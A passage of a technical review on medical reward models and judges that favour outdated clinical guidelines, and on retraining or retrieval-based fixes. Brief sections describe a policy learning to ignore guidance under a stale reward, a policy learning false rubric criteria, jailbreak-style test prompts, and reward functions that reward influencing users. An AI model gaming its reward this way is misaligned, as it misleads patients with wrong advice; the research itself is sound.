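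Those models learned to withhold answers rather than give outdated ones, and the questions weren't about professional standards. But if outdated scores behave similarly, a 5% failure rate spread across all of medicine would do less damage than the same rate with every failure on infant feeding. The team should therefore report failures by topic and by kind of change, as well as in total. The egg question in the peanut test helps with this, because if the old answer scores higher there too, the problem probably isn't limited to one recommendation.

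The test pairs should stay private and out of the training data. *Position: The Open Benchmark Paradox Must Be Resolved through Sovereign Medical Evaluation* argues that public medical benchmarks inevitably leak into training data, and that fixed ones also fall behind the guidelines. Leaks can happen within one team too. If engineers retrain the reward model on the pairs it failed and rerun the test, a pass may only mean that it memorized those pairs. Keeping some questions on each changed recommendation out of retraining makes the second test more informative.

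### What models that answer questions get wrong

Researchers have applied this kind of test mostly to models that answer questions. In the Google study, seven Gemini models wrote treatment plans for the 630 cases, which are based on advice that has changed. The autorater graded each plan on a four-point scale, and only the top grade counted as adherent. Given only the case, the models averaged 70.9% adherence to the new advice. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and putting the revised article in the prompt raised it by 15.0. When the prompt contained the superseded article instead, every model scored lower than it had with the case alone.

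The models did not necessarily give outdated advice in the other 29% of cases. On 3,200 ordinary cases that the researchers had not selected for recent changes, the same models averaged about 77%, so they often missed the top grade even when the advice was not new. The right article raised scores on those cases too, by about 9.5 points on average. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differ in subject and the autorater had extra instructions for the changed advice. Still, much of the shortfall on new advice may be ordinary incompleteness, such as leaving out a test, which researchers could mistake for outdated knowledge if they didn't have the ordinary cases as a control.

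The study also compared US and international versions of 82 articles, which yielded 731 pairs of cases. For example, the US version advises offering a statin to nearly everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, while the international version gives the British advice to offer one routinely only if the patient's ten-year risk is at least 10%. Unaided, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US cases. Web search raised the international scores by 4.2 points and slightly lowered the US ones. With the right regional article in the prompt, the models scored 82.4% on US cases and 77.0% on international ones, which narrowed the gap to 5.4 points. Some models used British terms such as "999" for an ambulance while still applying US thresholds, so local wording doesn't show that an answer follows the local standard.

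These figures depend on the autorater. It gave the same grade as physicians to 178 of 200 plans (89%), and was within one grade on 96%. But physicians gave 158 of the plans the top grade, so giving every plan the top grade would have produced 79% agreement. Of the 42 plans that physicians marked down, the autorater gave the top grade to 13. The agreement may also be inflated because the researchers measured it on the same plans they had used to tune the autorater's prompt, and because the physicians could see an earlier version's grade before deciding on their own. Nobody checked the autorater separately on the changed or regional advice. A team that uses a language model to grade its own tests should have professionals grade a fresh sample that includes plenty of bad answers, without seeing the model's grades.

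Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, also compared editions, but used multiple-choice questions. They traced guidelines through successive versions and wrote 721 questions about real changes, which they call TempoMed-Bench. (Wu, Xu and colleagues made up the outdated versions for another benchmark, ConflictMedQA, in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*.) Each TempoMed-Bench question has a current answer, an outdated answer, two answers that were never right, and "I don't know". The researchers asked each question three times with the options in different orders, since models can favor a position in the list.

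The two answers that were never right make it possible to tell outdated knowledge from ignorance. GPT-5 chose the current answer 71% of the time, the outdated one 15%, and the two wrong ones 3% between them. It was about ten times as likely to choose the outdated answer as either wrong one alone, so its mistakes were mostly outdated advice. For Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, the outdated answer was only about 2.4 times as likely, which suggests more guessing. A reward-model test can do the same by adding to each case a third answer that neither edition supports. If the third answer outscores the current one about as often as the outdated answer does, the team should look for a general weakness in the subject before blaming old labels.

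Guan and colleagues then asked the models what the earlier version of each guideline had recommended. Each model's accuracy on these historical questions was only 25% to 54% of its accuracy on the current ones. One search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy from 38% to 52% on historical questions and from 80% to 85% on current ones, but another lowered its accuracy on current questions by about 3 points. The researchers also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new statements for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at the right year for fewer than 4% of the guidelines. Models with this weakness would judge poorly whether a pediatrician was careless in 2004 or which lease standard applied to a 2018 balance sheet.

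*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) has a similar design but provides weaker evidence. It uses Cochrane systematic reviews instead of guidelines. It covers 1,535 research questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the conclusion had changed for 512 of them. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, and a 2019 review concluded that they may help a little. Eight models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and they gave the outdated label between 32% and 41% of the time.

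Vladika and colleagues interpret this as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge. But with three labels to choose from, a model guessing at random would pick the outdated one 33% of the time. The models' scores against the latest labels were also close to chance. These results show that the models didn't know the current conclusions, but are weak evidence that they had learned the old ones. The paper has better evidence from a larger set of 16,501 questions, on which average scores were lower for reviews published after 2016 than for those from any earlier year. The researchers also searched the training data of one open model, OLMo 2, and found more mentions of older reviews than of newer ones.

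*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* suggests that a model learns a guideline's new advice if its training data ends after the guideline comes out. The study used 363 multiple-choice questions about differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of a US guideline on treating COVID-19. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data ended before the later version, did much worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all scored over 90%. The newer models are also better at medical questions in general, so part of the improvement might not come from their later training cutoffs. Questions on advice that both versions share would separate the two explanations.

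Guan and colleagues instead found that each model's accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date its training data ended. The two results are compatible because people wrote about COVID-19 treatment constantly, so the new advice would have appeared many times in training text within months. An update to a guideline on a rarer disease may take years to become common there. The date a judge's training data ends is therefore weak evidence that it has learned a particular recommendation, and the test is still necessary.

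### From answering questions to scoring answers

A brief search found no published test of whether reward models or judges still favor superseded guidelines. The closest study is *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), in which Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested how 13 judges grade answers to general knowledge questions. They gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a false one. A candidate that matched the false reference should have counted as correct, but judges often rejected it because it contradicted what they had learned in training.

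On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets. Judges also did better on facts that change quickly, perhaps because they had learned them less firmly. Newly changed guidelines might be more like those facts than like settled science. A new guideline is at least true, so a judge may already have learned some of it. *Task Matters* (2025) reports, from 50 hand-checked examples, that GPT-4o tends to rely on its own knowledge when judging, and warns that stronger models may do the same. Lee and colleagues' GPT-5 results are more reassuring, but a team should run the test on the judge it uses.

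Some of the findings on question answering should also apply to scoring, depending on where the reward model gets its standard. A judge given a general criterion such as "gives accurate advice" relies on its own training, so it probably shares the weakness on recent changes and the bias toward US advice. For a reward model trained on preference pairs, the age of the labels may matter more. If a team starts from a language model that knows the 2017 peanut advice and trains it on labels from 2001, the resulting reward model could favor waiting until age three.

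The percentages probably don't carry over to a scorer. A model has to recall every necessary step to write a treatment plan that follows the guidelines, while a scorer only has to recognize the better of two answers, which should usually be easier. But a scorer can favor the wrong answer because of its length or style, a problem that doesn't arise in a multiple-choice test.

A slight preference for outdated advice can also do more harm in a reward model than in the model that answers users. If a model gives an outdated answer 15% of the time, 15% of the people who ask that question get outdated advice. But if a reward model scores the outdated answer even slightly higher than the current one, training can make the policy give it almost every time, as in the earlier example with two guidelines. A small gap in favor of the old advice should therefore count as a failure, even if it is tiny compared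 with the gaps on the control pairs.

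## Retraining the reward model on corrected judgments

If a reward model trained on preference pairs fails the test for outdated advice, the team can relabel the affected pairs, add new pairs, give old pairs less weight, edit the model's weights directly, or train a new model from scratch. For a change that affects a few hundred pairs, these options are listed roughly from least to most expensive. Very little of the evidence comes from medical reward models. Most comes from question-answering models or from reward models in other fields, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often.

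### One change, several corrections

In an invented example, a team has 1,000 pairs that compare advice to avoid peanut with advice to introduce it early. It collected 900 of them two years ago, before the standard changed, and raters chose avoidance in 90%. It collected the other 100 this month, and raters chose early introduction in 90%. Across all 1,000 pairs, raters chose avoidance 820 times and early introduction 180 times, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives avoidance a lead of ln(820/180), or about 1.5 points.

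The team also has 900 pairs from two years ago on whether a six-month-old can have honey. That advice hasn't changed, so a good correction would leave these pairs unchanged.

| What the team does | Share favoring early peanut | Lead for early peanut | What the 900 honey pairs count for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pools all the pairs | 18% | −1.5 | 900 |
| Relabels the 810 outdated peanut pairs | 99% | +4.6 | 900 |
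| Removes the 900 old peanut pairs | 90% | +2.2 | 900 |
| Collects 6,200 more new peanut pairs | 80% | +1.4 | 900 |
| Cuts all two-year-old pairs to one ninth of their weight | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Cuts all two-year-old pairs to 1.6% of their weight | 80% | +1.4 | 14 |

### Relabeling the affected pairs

To relabel, a team needs its original pairs, a way to find the affected ones, and someone who can apply the new standard. The register's links identify the affected pairs. In the example, 810 of the 900 affected labels change. The other 90 stay the same because raters had already chosen the answer that is now correct, so a script that flipped all 900 would get those 90 wrong.

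Flipping a label can also reward a bad answer. Suppose an old pair compares "wait until she is three" with "give her a handful of whole peanuts at five months". The first answer is outdated, but the second could choke the baby. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, call this mistake the false dichotomy. In their method, TRACE, a language model checks both answers in each pair against the new policy. If only the rejected answer complies, TRACE reverses the preference. If neither complies, it trains the model away from both. If the preferred answer still complies, it keeps the pair unchanged.

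For a reward model, if both answers in a pair are bad, the team needs a third, correct answer to pair with each of them. TRACE's rule for keeping pairs also retains some that are out of date. When a guideline accepts a second drug as an alternative to the first, an old pair that prefers the first drug passes the check because that answer still complies. The reward model would then keep scoring the second drug lower. The team should relabel such pairs as ties or remove them.

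The experiments updated language models directly, without a separate reward model, and the new rules concerned safety and tone instead of clinical guidelines. In a later version of the work, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model followed the new rules in 70.7% of its responses when updated with the full method, and in 58.1% when updated without the sorting step. But relabeling by language model did not match complete relabeling. In the 2025 version, human judges preferred a model trained on a full set of new labels to the model updated with TRACE in 68.2% of comparisons on one dataset and 74.6% on another.

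Professionals don't have to reread every pair. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) corrected a set of questions that ask for a medical risk score based on a patient's notes. They ran a language model five times on each question without showing it the original answer, and generally kept a new answer if at least four runs agreed. By this measure, at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians then worked out their own answers for 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

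Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model with GRPO, one rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Late in training, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% on the physicians' 50 cases, compared with 38.4% for the other copy. It also scored about one point higher on related medical tests. The errors they describe were mostly misread notes and faulty formulas, not superseded standards, and the reward came from a fixed answer instead of a learned model. Still, the division of labor suits a guideline change, because a language model can screen thousands of pairs and professionals can read the ones where it disagrees with the old label. Professionals should also have the final say, since the new labels were wrong in 13 of the 50 disputed cases.

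A team whose pairs aren't linked to guidelines can start from the reward model's errors. An influence function estimates how much each training example pushed a model toward or away from the right result on a small validation set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies the technique to reward models whose training data contained deliberately flipped labels. Reversing the most harmful labels and retraining raised accuracy by up to 14% on one validation set and 16% on another, but slightly lowered it on two others. A team could use some of the peanut tests its reward model failed as the validation set, and the method might also find old pairs about egg or infant formula.

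### Adding new pairs

A team that bought a finished reward model has no old pairs to relabel, but it can train the model further on new pairs. New pairs are also necessary when a guideline covers a question for the first time, because no old pairs about it exist. To make new pairs, the team needs new answers and raters who know the current standard.

If the old pairs stay in the training data, they can outweigh the new ones. In the peanut example, it takes 6,300 new pairs to raise the share favoring early introduction to 80%. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a model that reviews advertisements, warns of the same problem after a change in advertising policy. Its developers first train on a mixture of new and historical examples, then use the model to challenge historical labels that conflict with the new policy.

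Removing the outdated pairs is simpler than relabeling them. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares removal with flipping for unreliable preference data in general, and points out that such data has at least six causes and that flipping a label only helps when the rater chose the wrong answer. After a guideline change the cause is known, so the case for relabeling is stronger. Removal is still reasonable for pairs that nobody has time to read, but in the peanut example it leaves 100 pairs that cover fewer kinds of patients and fewer ways of asking than the original 1,000.

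Many teams would have a language model write the new answers, as Jin and colleagues did for their medical reward model. Someone should check that those answers apply the whole revision. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. In a sample of 300 responses reviewed by two clinicians, 144 were incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically incorrect. A reward model trained on such answers would learn to reward partly updated advice.

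How a team groups its new examples may also matter. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on updates to US cancer guidelines. They wrote the same updates as questions in four formats and kept the training budget equal. The most effective format, which presented several related cases together with one shared list of possible answers, raised accuracy on a cancer staging test from 57.6% to 64.8%, while the other three reached 61.5% to 62.7%.

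This was a model that answers questions, and a reward model might respond differently. But it would be easy to write a similar set of peanut pairs. They could describe a baby with severe eczema, a baby with a large skin reaction and a baby with two allergic parents, and offer the same answers for all three: start now, ask about testing first, or see a specialist. Pairs like these teach the reward model what the new advice is and where it stops applying.

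### Discounting old pairs by age

Relabeling and removal require the team to know what changed. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) proposes non-stationary DPO, a method that needs only the date of each preference pair. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the policy is to produce it than it was at the start of training.

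The method begins by adding time to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, t) − r(B, t))))

The score r can now be different in 2001 and 2017. Since the team wants only the scores for the present, T, the method fits those to all the pairs but gives older pairs less influence. It multiplies each pair's usual loss by

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. If one time step is a month, last month's pairs have a weight of 1, and pairs 24 months older have a weight of γ^24. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary training. Son and colleagues first write this loss for an explicit reward model, so a team could use it there too, although their experiments train policies.

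In the peanut example, let w be the weight of each old pair. The old advice has 810w + 10 votes and the new advice has 90w + 90. The old advice loses only if

810w + 10 < 90w + 90, or equivalently w < 1/9

For early introduction to win a bare majority of the weighted votes after 24 months, γ^24 must be below 1/9, so the monthly discount γ must be below about 0.91. For it to win 80%, w must fall to about 1.6%, which requires a γ of about 0.84.

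The same discount applies to every other old pair. At a weight of one ninth, the 900 honey pairs now count for only as much as the 100 new peanut pairs, which favor giving a food early. The discount alone wouldn't change the best-fitting reward gap between two fixed honey answers, because it reduces the weight of all the honey labels equally. But the reward model uses the same parameters for every question, so the peanut pairs can also affect how it scores honey answers.

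Giving the old pairs less weight also makes them less able to offset a bad batch of new labels. Suppose 95% of the 900 old honey labels are right, and the team adds 100 new ones from raters who confuse honey with peanut and get 60% wrong. With every pair at full weight, 89.5% of the total weight still favors waiting until age one. That share falls to 67.5% if the old pairs are weighted at one ninth, and to 47% if they are weighted at 1.6%, at which point the reward model would favor giving honey to babies.

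Collecting labels for longer doesn't solve this, because with a steady flow of labels and a monthly discount of 0.91, the total weight of all past pairs never exceeds that of about 11 months of undiscounted labels. In the Spanish guidelines, about 86% of recommendations were still valid after two years. Discounting by age would remove eight ninths of the weight from judgments based on these valid recommendations in order to correct the other 14%, whereas relabeling changes only the judgments that are wrong.

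### What the theory assumes

Son and colleagues assume a limit, B, on the total change in preferences over time, measured as the sum of the distances between the best parameters of consecutive periods. The change doesn't have to be gradual, and a single sudden reversal is allowed if it fits within the limit. They also assume that the team knows B, that every period has a minimum number of pairs, and that the policy's scores are a weighted sum of fixed features.

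Under these assumptions, they prove a bound on regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy by today's standard. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features and n the number of pairs. With B fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs. For standard methods that assume preferences never change, the corresponding bounds shrink with n^(−1/2), so four times as many are enough. If standards keep changing at a steady pace, B grows along with the data and the bound stops shrinking altogether.

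The proof uses a discount of γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where T is the number of periods. As a made-up example, suppose B is 2, the model has 4,096 features, and the data covers 24 months. The discount is then about 0.995, and two-year-old pairs keep about 90% of their weight. This may be sensible for the model as a whole, because so little has changed, but it would leave the peanut advice wrong, since correcting that takes a discount below 0.91. No single discount can suit both the peanut advice and the unchanged recommendations.

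### How well discounting worked

The first experiment used simulated preferences that stayed fixed for 33 periods, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO failed to learn the final preferences. The new method judged more than 80% of test pairs correctly with discounts anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97. Using only the most recent pairs also worked, but the results were more sensitive to the cutoff. A cutoff that was too early let in conflicting pairs, and one that was too late slowed training.

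The researchers then trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 pairs spread over 100 periods. One reward model labeled the pairs from before a certain date, and another labeled the rest. When the two disagreed on nearly all pairs and the change was recent, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, discounting did about as well as ordinary DPO. It also did no harm when preferences hadn't changed.

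In another experiment, labels moved gradually from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety, and discounting improved accuracy by more than 10 points. In a third, survey opinions drifted from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it. Adding the time period to the text of each question, with no discount, made little difference. A team therefore can't count on a reward model learning to separate old standards from new ones just because each pair has a date.

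At least half of the pairs changed in these experiments, far more than in a typical two years of medical guidelines. The results on smaller changes suggest that discounting older pairs would barely improve a medical reward model's overall accuracy. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, the researchers also used the date of the change to set the discount, which left pairs from just before that date with less than 1% of full weight. A team that knows which recommendation changed, and when, can apply such a discount to that recommendation's pairs alone, which amounts to removing the old ones. Discounting all older pairs makes more sense when the change is widespread and hard to identify precisely, such as a gradual shift in what raters consider a suitable tone.

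### Learning from preferences that keep changing

Continual reward learning, in which a system keeps adjusting to new feedback, is still at an early stage. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists it as a direction for future work. A later survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), describes methods that help preserve earlier behavior during each round of training. One of them, LifeAlign, keeps a condensed memory of past preferences. The survey also argues that when the goals themselves change, forgetting is less of a problem than conflict between old and new preferences. Unless somebody removed the 2000 peanut advice, a memory of past preferences would preserve it along with the honey advice.

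*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes that a model infer current preferences from a few examples in its input instead of being retrained. Its main finding is that examples showing only which answer people chose are not enough. Adding how long each person took to choose solves the problem in theory, but a team whose old pairs lack response times can't recover them.

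It is also hard to decide which preferences should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a reward model can lock in people's preferences as they were when it was trained. They compare eight ways of choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences and find flaws in all of them. Some reward the system for influencing people in undesirable ways, and others are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. This is less of a problem for professional standards, because an issuing body decides which version is current. But users may have learned outdated advice from the system itself and rate it highly for that reason, so new labels should come from raters who have the current guideline in front of them.

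Companies do retrain reward models repeatedly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chat model, developed using reward models and a regularly refreshed stock of human preferences. With version 12, one measure of user engagement fell by 2.9%, even though a reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. A second reward model trained on separate data could also be a useful check on medical accuracy, though that is a very different goal from engagement.

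### Editing the weights

Knowledge editing changes what a model has learned about a particular fact without general retraining. Some methods alter a small part of the weights. Knowledge editing looks attractive for a reward model because it needs no old pairs and little computing. *MedREK* (2025), a paper on editing medical language models, describes two requirements that fit the peanut test well. An edit should carry over to similar questions (generality) and leave unrelated ones alone (locality).

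So far, the medical evidence on editing is discouraging. Huang and colleagues compared editing with their other ways of updating Qwen3-4B. AlphaEdit, which edits the weights, raised accuracy on cancer staging only from 57.6% to 57.9%, and it lowered the model's score on HealthBench Professional, a test based on real conversations with clinicians, from 0.247 to 0.087. Another editing method, RECIPE, raised staging accuracy to 63.8%, but its HealthBench score was 0.099. The best format for ordinary training improved both, to 64.8% and 0.263.

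Editing methods replace one answer with another, but an edit to a reward model would have to change the gap between two scores, however the two answers are phrased. According to *MedREK*, research on medical editing has concentrated on one fact at a time, and a new edition of a guideline can change dozens. Until someone shows that editing works on reward models, a team should treat it as an experiment.

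### Training a new reward model from the start

The option that needs the most resources is to start again from the language model the reward model was built from and train it on the full corrected set of pairs. This requires the starting model, all the original data and enough computing for a complete run. The new reward model doesn't inherit the old one's scores, but retraining doesn't find outdated labels, so a new model trained on the 1,000 uncorrected peanut pairs would favor avoidance by the same 1.5 points.

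Retraining can also change scores on questions the team didn't mean to affect, especially if the team switches to a newer starting model at the same time. The team then has to repeat all its tests. Complete retraining is easiest to justify when many recommendations have changed, or when a smaller correction has failed on related questions.

### Old advice that survives the correction

A reward model corrected without complete relabeling may favor the new advice on the questions it was trained on but still favor the old advice when a parent words a question differently. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested their updated policies with prompts designed to make them break the new rules. When they placed a request inside a fictional story, the policies updated with TRACE broke the rules 27.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for policies trained on complete new labels. With prompts that discouraged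 refusal, the figures were 19.7% and 12.8%. Parents' questions about peanut aren't adversarial like these prompts, but the gap suggests that the TRACE update generalized less well beyond its training examples.

Old advice seems more likely to persist after some kinds of change than others. In tests of Qwen3-4B, Zeng and colleagues found outdated content in 10.7% of responses when a revision had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 10.6% when it had widened the group of patients, 9.2% when it had narrowed the group, and 3.0% when it had added a new recommendation. These tests supplied the new text to the models, so the rates after retraining could be quite different. But it makes sense that old advice is harder to remove when most of the sentence is still true. After a change in strength or eligibility, the team should write more test pairs than usual.

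### Damage to other judgments

Further training on a narrow set of pairs can weaken what a model learned before. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained first to be harmless and then to be helpful. The second stage reduced its average margin in favor of harmless answers from 0.925 to 0.707, about 24%, though the model still preferred harmless answers more often than not. A loss of that size in a medical reward model might not change which answer scores higher on clear questions, but it could on close ones.

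Some methods reduce how much a reward model forgets when it is retrained. *FLoRA* (2025), a robotics paper, adapts a reward model to new preferences by adding a small set of weights, and reports that this prevents the forgetting that ordinary further training causes. *HPSv3++* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated images, removes the part of each update that conflicts with what the model learned from earlier data.

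After a reversal, that second method could backfire. The part of the update that conflicts with the old peanut pairs is the correction itself, so the method would protect the outdated advice. The team would have to remove the affected pairs from the earlier data first. TRACE similarly holds the model close to its original behavior only on pairs where the old preference still stands. Without that restraint, the Llama model followed the new policy slightly more often (71.5% instead of 70.7%), but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 64.1% instead of 70.2%.

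To check for damage, the team can rerun its control pairs and compare the gaps before and after the update, but the controls must also be current. Huang and colleagues also tested their models on an older set of questions about cancer guidelines. Only 43.8% of the questions on a common form of lung cancer still agreed with the current guideline, and every updated model scored lower on them than the original. On the liver cancer questions, 92.2% of which still agreed, the best update raised the score from 63.1% to 82.1%. Someone who looked only at the lung cancer scores could have restored the old model, believing that the updates had damaged it.

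## Giving the reward model the current guideline when it scores

Retraining puts the new advice into the reward model's weights, so the maintainer has to retrain it after every revision. A retrieval-conditioned reward model instead looks up the relevant guideline text each time it scores an answer, so the maintainer only has to update the guideline library. This only works if the search finds the right passage and the model follows it.

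### From a question to a score

Take the parent from the peanut test, whose five-month-old daughter has severe eczema and two parents with allergies. Scoring the answers to her question takes five steps:

1. Form a query from the case, including the baby's age, the eczema, the family history, the country and the date.
2. Filter the library by date and jurisdiction, so that only texts in force in the United States on that date remain.
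3. Fetch the passage, here the 2017 recommendation with its definition of high risk and its exception for infants with a large skin reaction.
4. Score every answer to the question against that passage.
5. Log the query, the passage, its edition and the scores.

In the notation used earlier, the score changes from r(question, answer) to r(question, answer, passage).

The search query for the guideline should leave out the answer being scored. An answer that recommends waiting until age three is closer to the Academy's 2000 statement than to the 2017 addendum, so including it in the query makes the search more likely to return the text that supports it. Two answers to the same question could then be scored against different guidelines, and comparing their scores would mean little.

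The filter needs the dates when a text was in force, which may differ from its publication date, as with IFRS 16. If the question is whether a pediatrician was careless in 2004, the filter should use that year and return the 2000 statement, so the library has to keep old editions, each with an end date. The search also has to apply the team's rule for choosing between authorities, or it may return whichever body's text best matches the query.

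The log lets the maintainer find every score that relied on a passage later shown to be wrong. It works best alongside version records, which the next section covers.

### Why the policy's own search isn't enough

Many AI systems already search for current information before they answer. This can improve the answers users see, but it doesn't change the reward model. If the policy finds the 2017 addendum and follows it, a reward model trained on the 2001 labels still scores the answer about 2.9 points below "wait until three".

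Training can then teach the policy to ignore the guidance it found. Suppose the policy recommends introducing peanut early 95% of the time when the addendum is in its input. The earlier formula for the effect of training predicts that this share will fall to 50% if β, the penalty on drift, is 1, and to 5% if β is 0.5. A developer who saw the policy citing the right guideline before training might not expect this drop.

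If only the reward model gets the guideline passage, training puts the current advice into the policy's weights, where it will go out of date. If the policy gets the passage too, training can reward it for following the text it is given. That behavior should remain useful after the next revision, though the team would have to test this.

### Checking reasoning against retrieved documents

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, built a reward model that reads retrieved medical documents as it scores. It's a process reward model, meaning that it scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. For each step, it estimates the probability that the step is correct, and the lowest of these becomes the score for the whole solution:

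score = min(r1, r2, …, rK)

One bad step is therefore enough to sink a solution.

A large language model labeled the training data by marking each step of a solution right or wrong, given the question, the correct answer and retrieved documents. Yun and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict those marks without seeing the correct answer. The data cost less than $20. On 180 steps from six questions, the labels' correlation with medical experts' judgments was 0.74 for easier questions and 0.71 for harder ones. A common alternative, which judges a step by how often continuing from it leads to the right answer, had correlations of 0.64 and 0.34.

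In one of the paper's cases, a solution claimed that posterior urethral valves, a blockage in a fetus's urinary tract, can cause too much amniotic fluid. A conventional process reward model gave this step a fairly high score. Med-PRM had a document stating that the condition leads to too little fluid, and its scores fell sharply from that step onward.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the original Llama model was right 68.8% of the time on average across 64 solutions per question. Taking the most common answer raised this to 74.9%, and weighting each solution by Med-PRM's score raised it to 78.2%. Retrieval accounts for only part of that last gain, since a version trained without documents already did better than conventional process reward models, and adding documents improved it further.

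The evidence that Med-PRM helps with training a policy is weaker. Yun and colleagues used its scores to choose solutions for further training of the Llama model. The retrained model averaged 67.2% on MedQA, slightly below the original, so the training didn't improve a typical answer on this test. With the most common of 64 answers as the final answer, the retrained model scored 75.0% and the original 74.9%. Weighting the solutions by Med-PRM's scores raised these results to 79.2% and 78.2%, which shows that the reward model was good at choosing among answers.

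Exam questions also reveal little about outdated standards, since most of their answers probably don't depend on the latest edition of a guideline. Med-PRM searches with the question and a solution, which at test time is picked at random from those the policy wrote. If the advice has changed, that solution might contain the old advice and cause the search to retrieve the old text. A team adapting the method for guidelines would do better to search with the question alone.

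### Building a rubric from search results

A developer can also retrieve evidence earlier, when writing the rubric. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each medical question into three to five searches of authoritative sites. The model merges the top five results into one summary, then splits the summary into separate facts. It also works out from the conversation what the user needs, such as a question about missing symptoms. It uses these facts and needs to write weighted criteria, then checks the criteria for gaps and unsupported claims.

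Chen and colleagues tested their retrieval-built rubrics against physicians' rubrics for 254 HealthBench conversations. Their rubrics covered 50.2% of the physicians' requirements, compared with 40.8% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without searching. Only 29% of the requirements in the retrieval-built rubrics matched anything the physicians had written, about the same as for GPT-4o. Some of the unmatched requirements may still be correct, and a requirement from a guideline newer than the physicians' rubric would count as a mismatch.

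They also took good answers and introduced one clinically important error into each, such as removing a warning. With the retrieval-built rubrics, a judge preferred the good answer in 38% of pairs and called the rest ties. The figure was 30% with GPT-4o's rubrics and about 19% with no rubric. In most pairs, even the best rubrics would give a policy no extra reward for avoiding the error.

The retrieved facts may account for less of the improvement than they seem to. Removing the component that works out the user's needs cut coverage on HealthBench by 14.6 percentage points, while removing the one that splits the evidence into facts cut it by 0.4. A team that wants rubrics to follow current guidelines should test directly whether they do, because coverage can rise for other reasons.

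Each rubric took six calls to a language model and about 43 seconds. At that speed, 5,000 questions would take about 60 hours one at a time, although a team could run many at once. The team would need to create a rubric only once per question, not once per answer, so the work is manageable. However, a saved rubric reflects the guidelines from the day of the search, and it goes out of date like any other rubric unless the team repeats the search.

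Chen and colleagues used their rubrics to grade and revise answers, not to train a policy. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on theirs in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. For each of 1,000 questions, including 400 on medicine and drugs, a model ran up to ten rounds of searches and wrote a list of criteria. The reward was the share of criteria an answer met. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions, training on rubrics written by GPT-5 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 69.9 to 73.7. Training on the rubrics that came with the source datasets raised it to 73.2, so the search-built rubrics were about as useful as the existing ones.

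Search can also introduce a false criterion. If one criterion in ten is false, a correct answer scores 0.9 and an answer that is wrong only on that point scores 1, so the policy would learn the mistake. Mei and colleagues also had the policy write its own rubrics over several rounds, and report a clinical case where this process corrected a factual error without outside supervision.

It would be unwise to count on that. When they deliberately continued the process with a larger model, its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. They attribute the collapse to compounding errors, because each round's rubrics come from a policy that the previous round has already distorted. A better safeguard is to link every criterion to the passage behind it. Their method records this evidence, so a professional can check whether the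 passage is still in force and supports the criterion.

### ConflictMedQA

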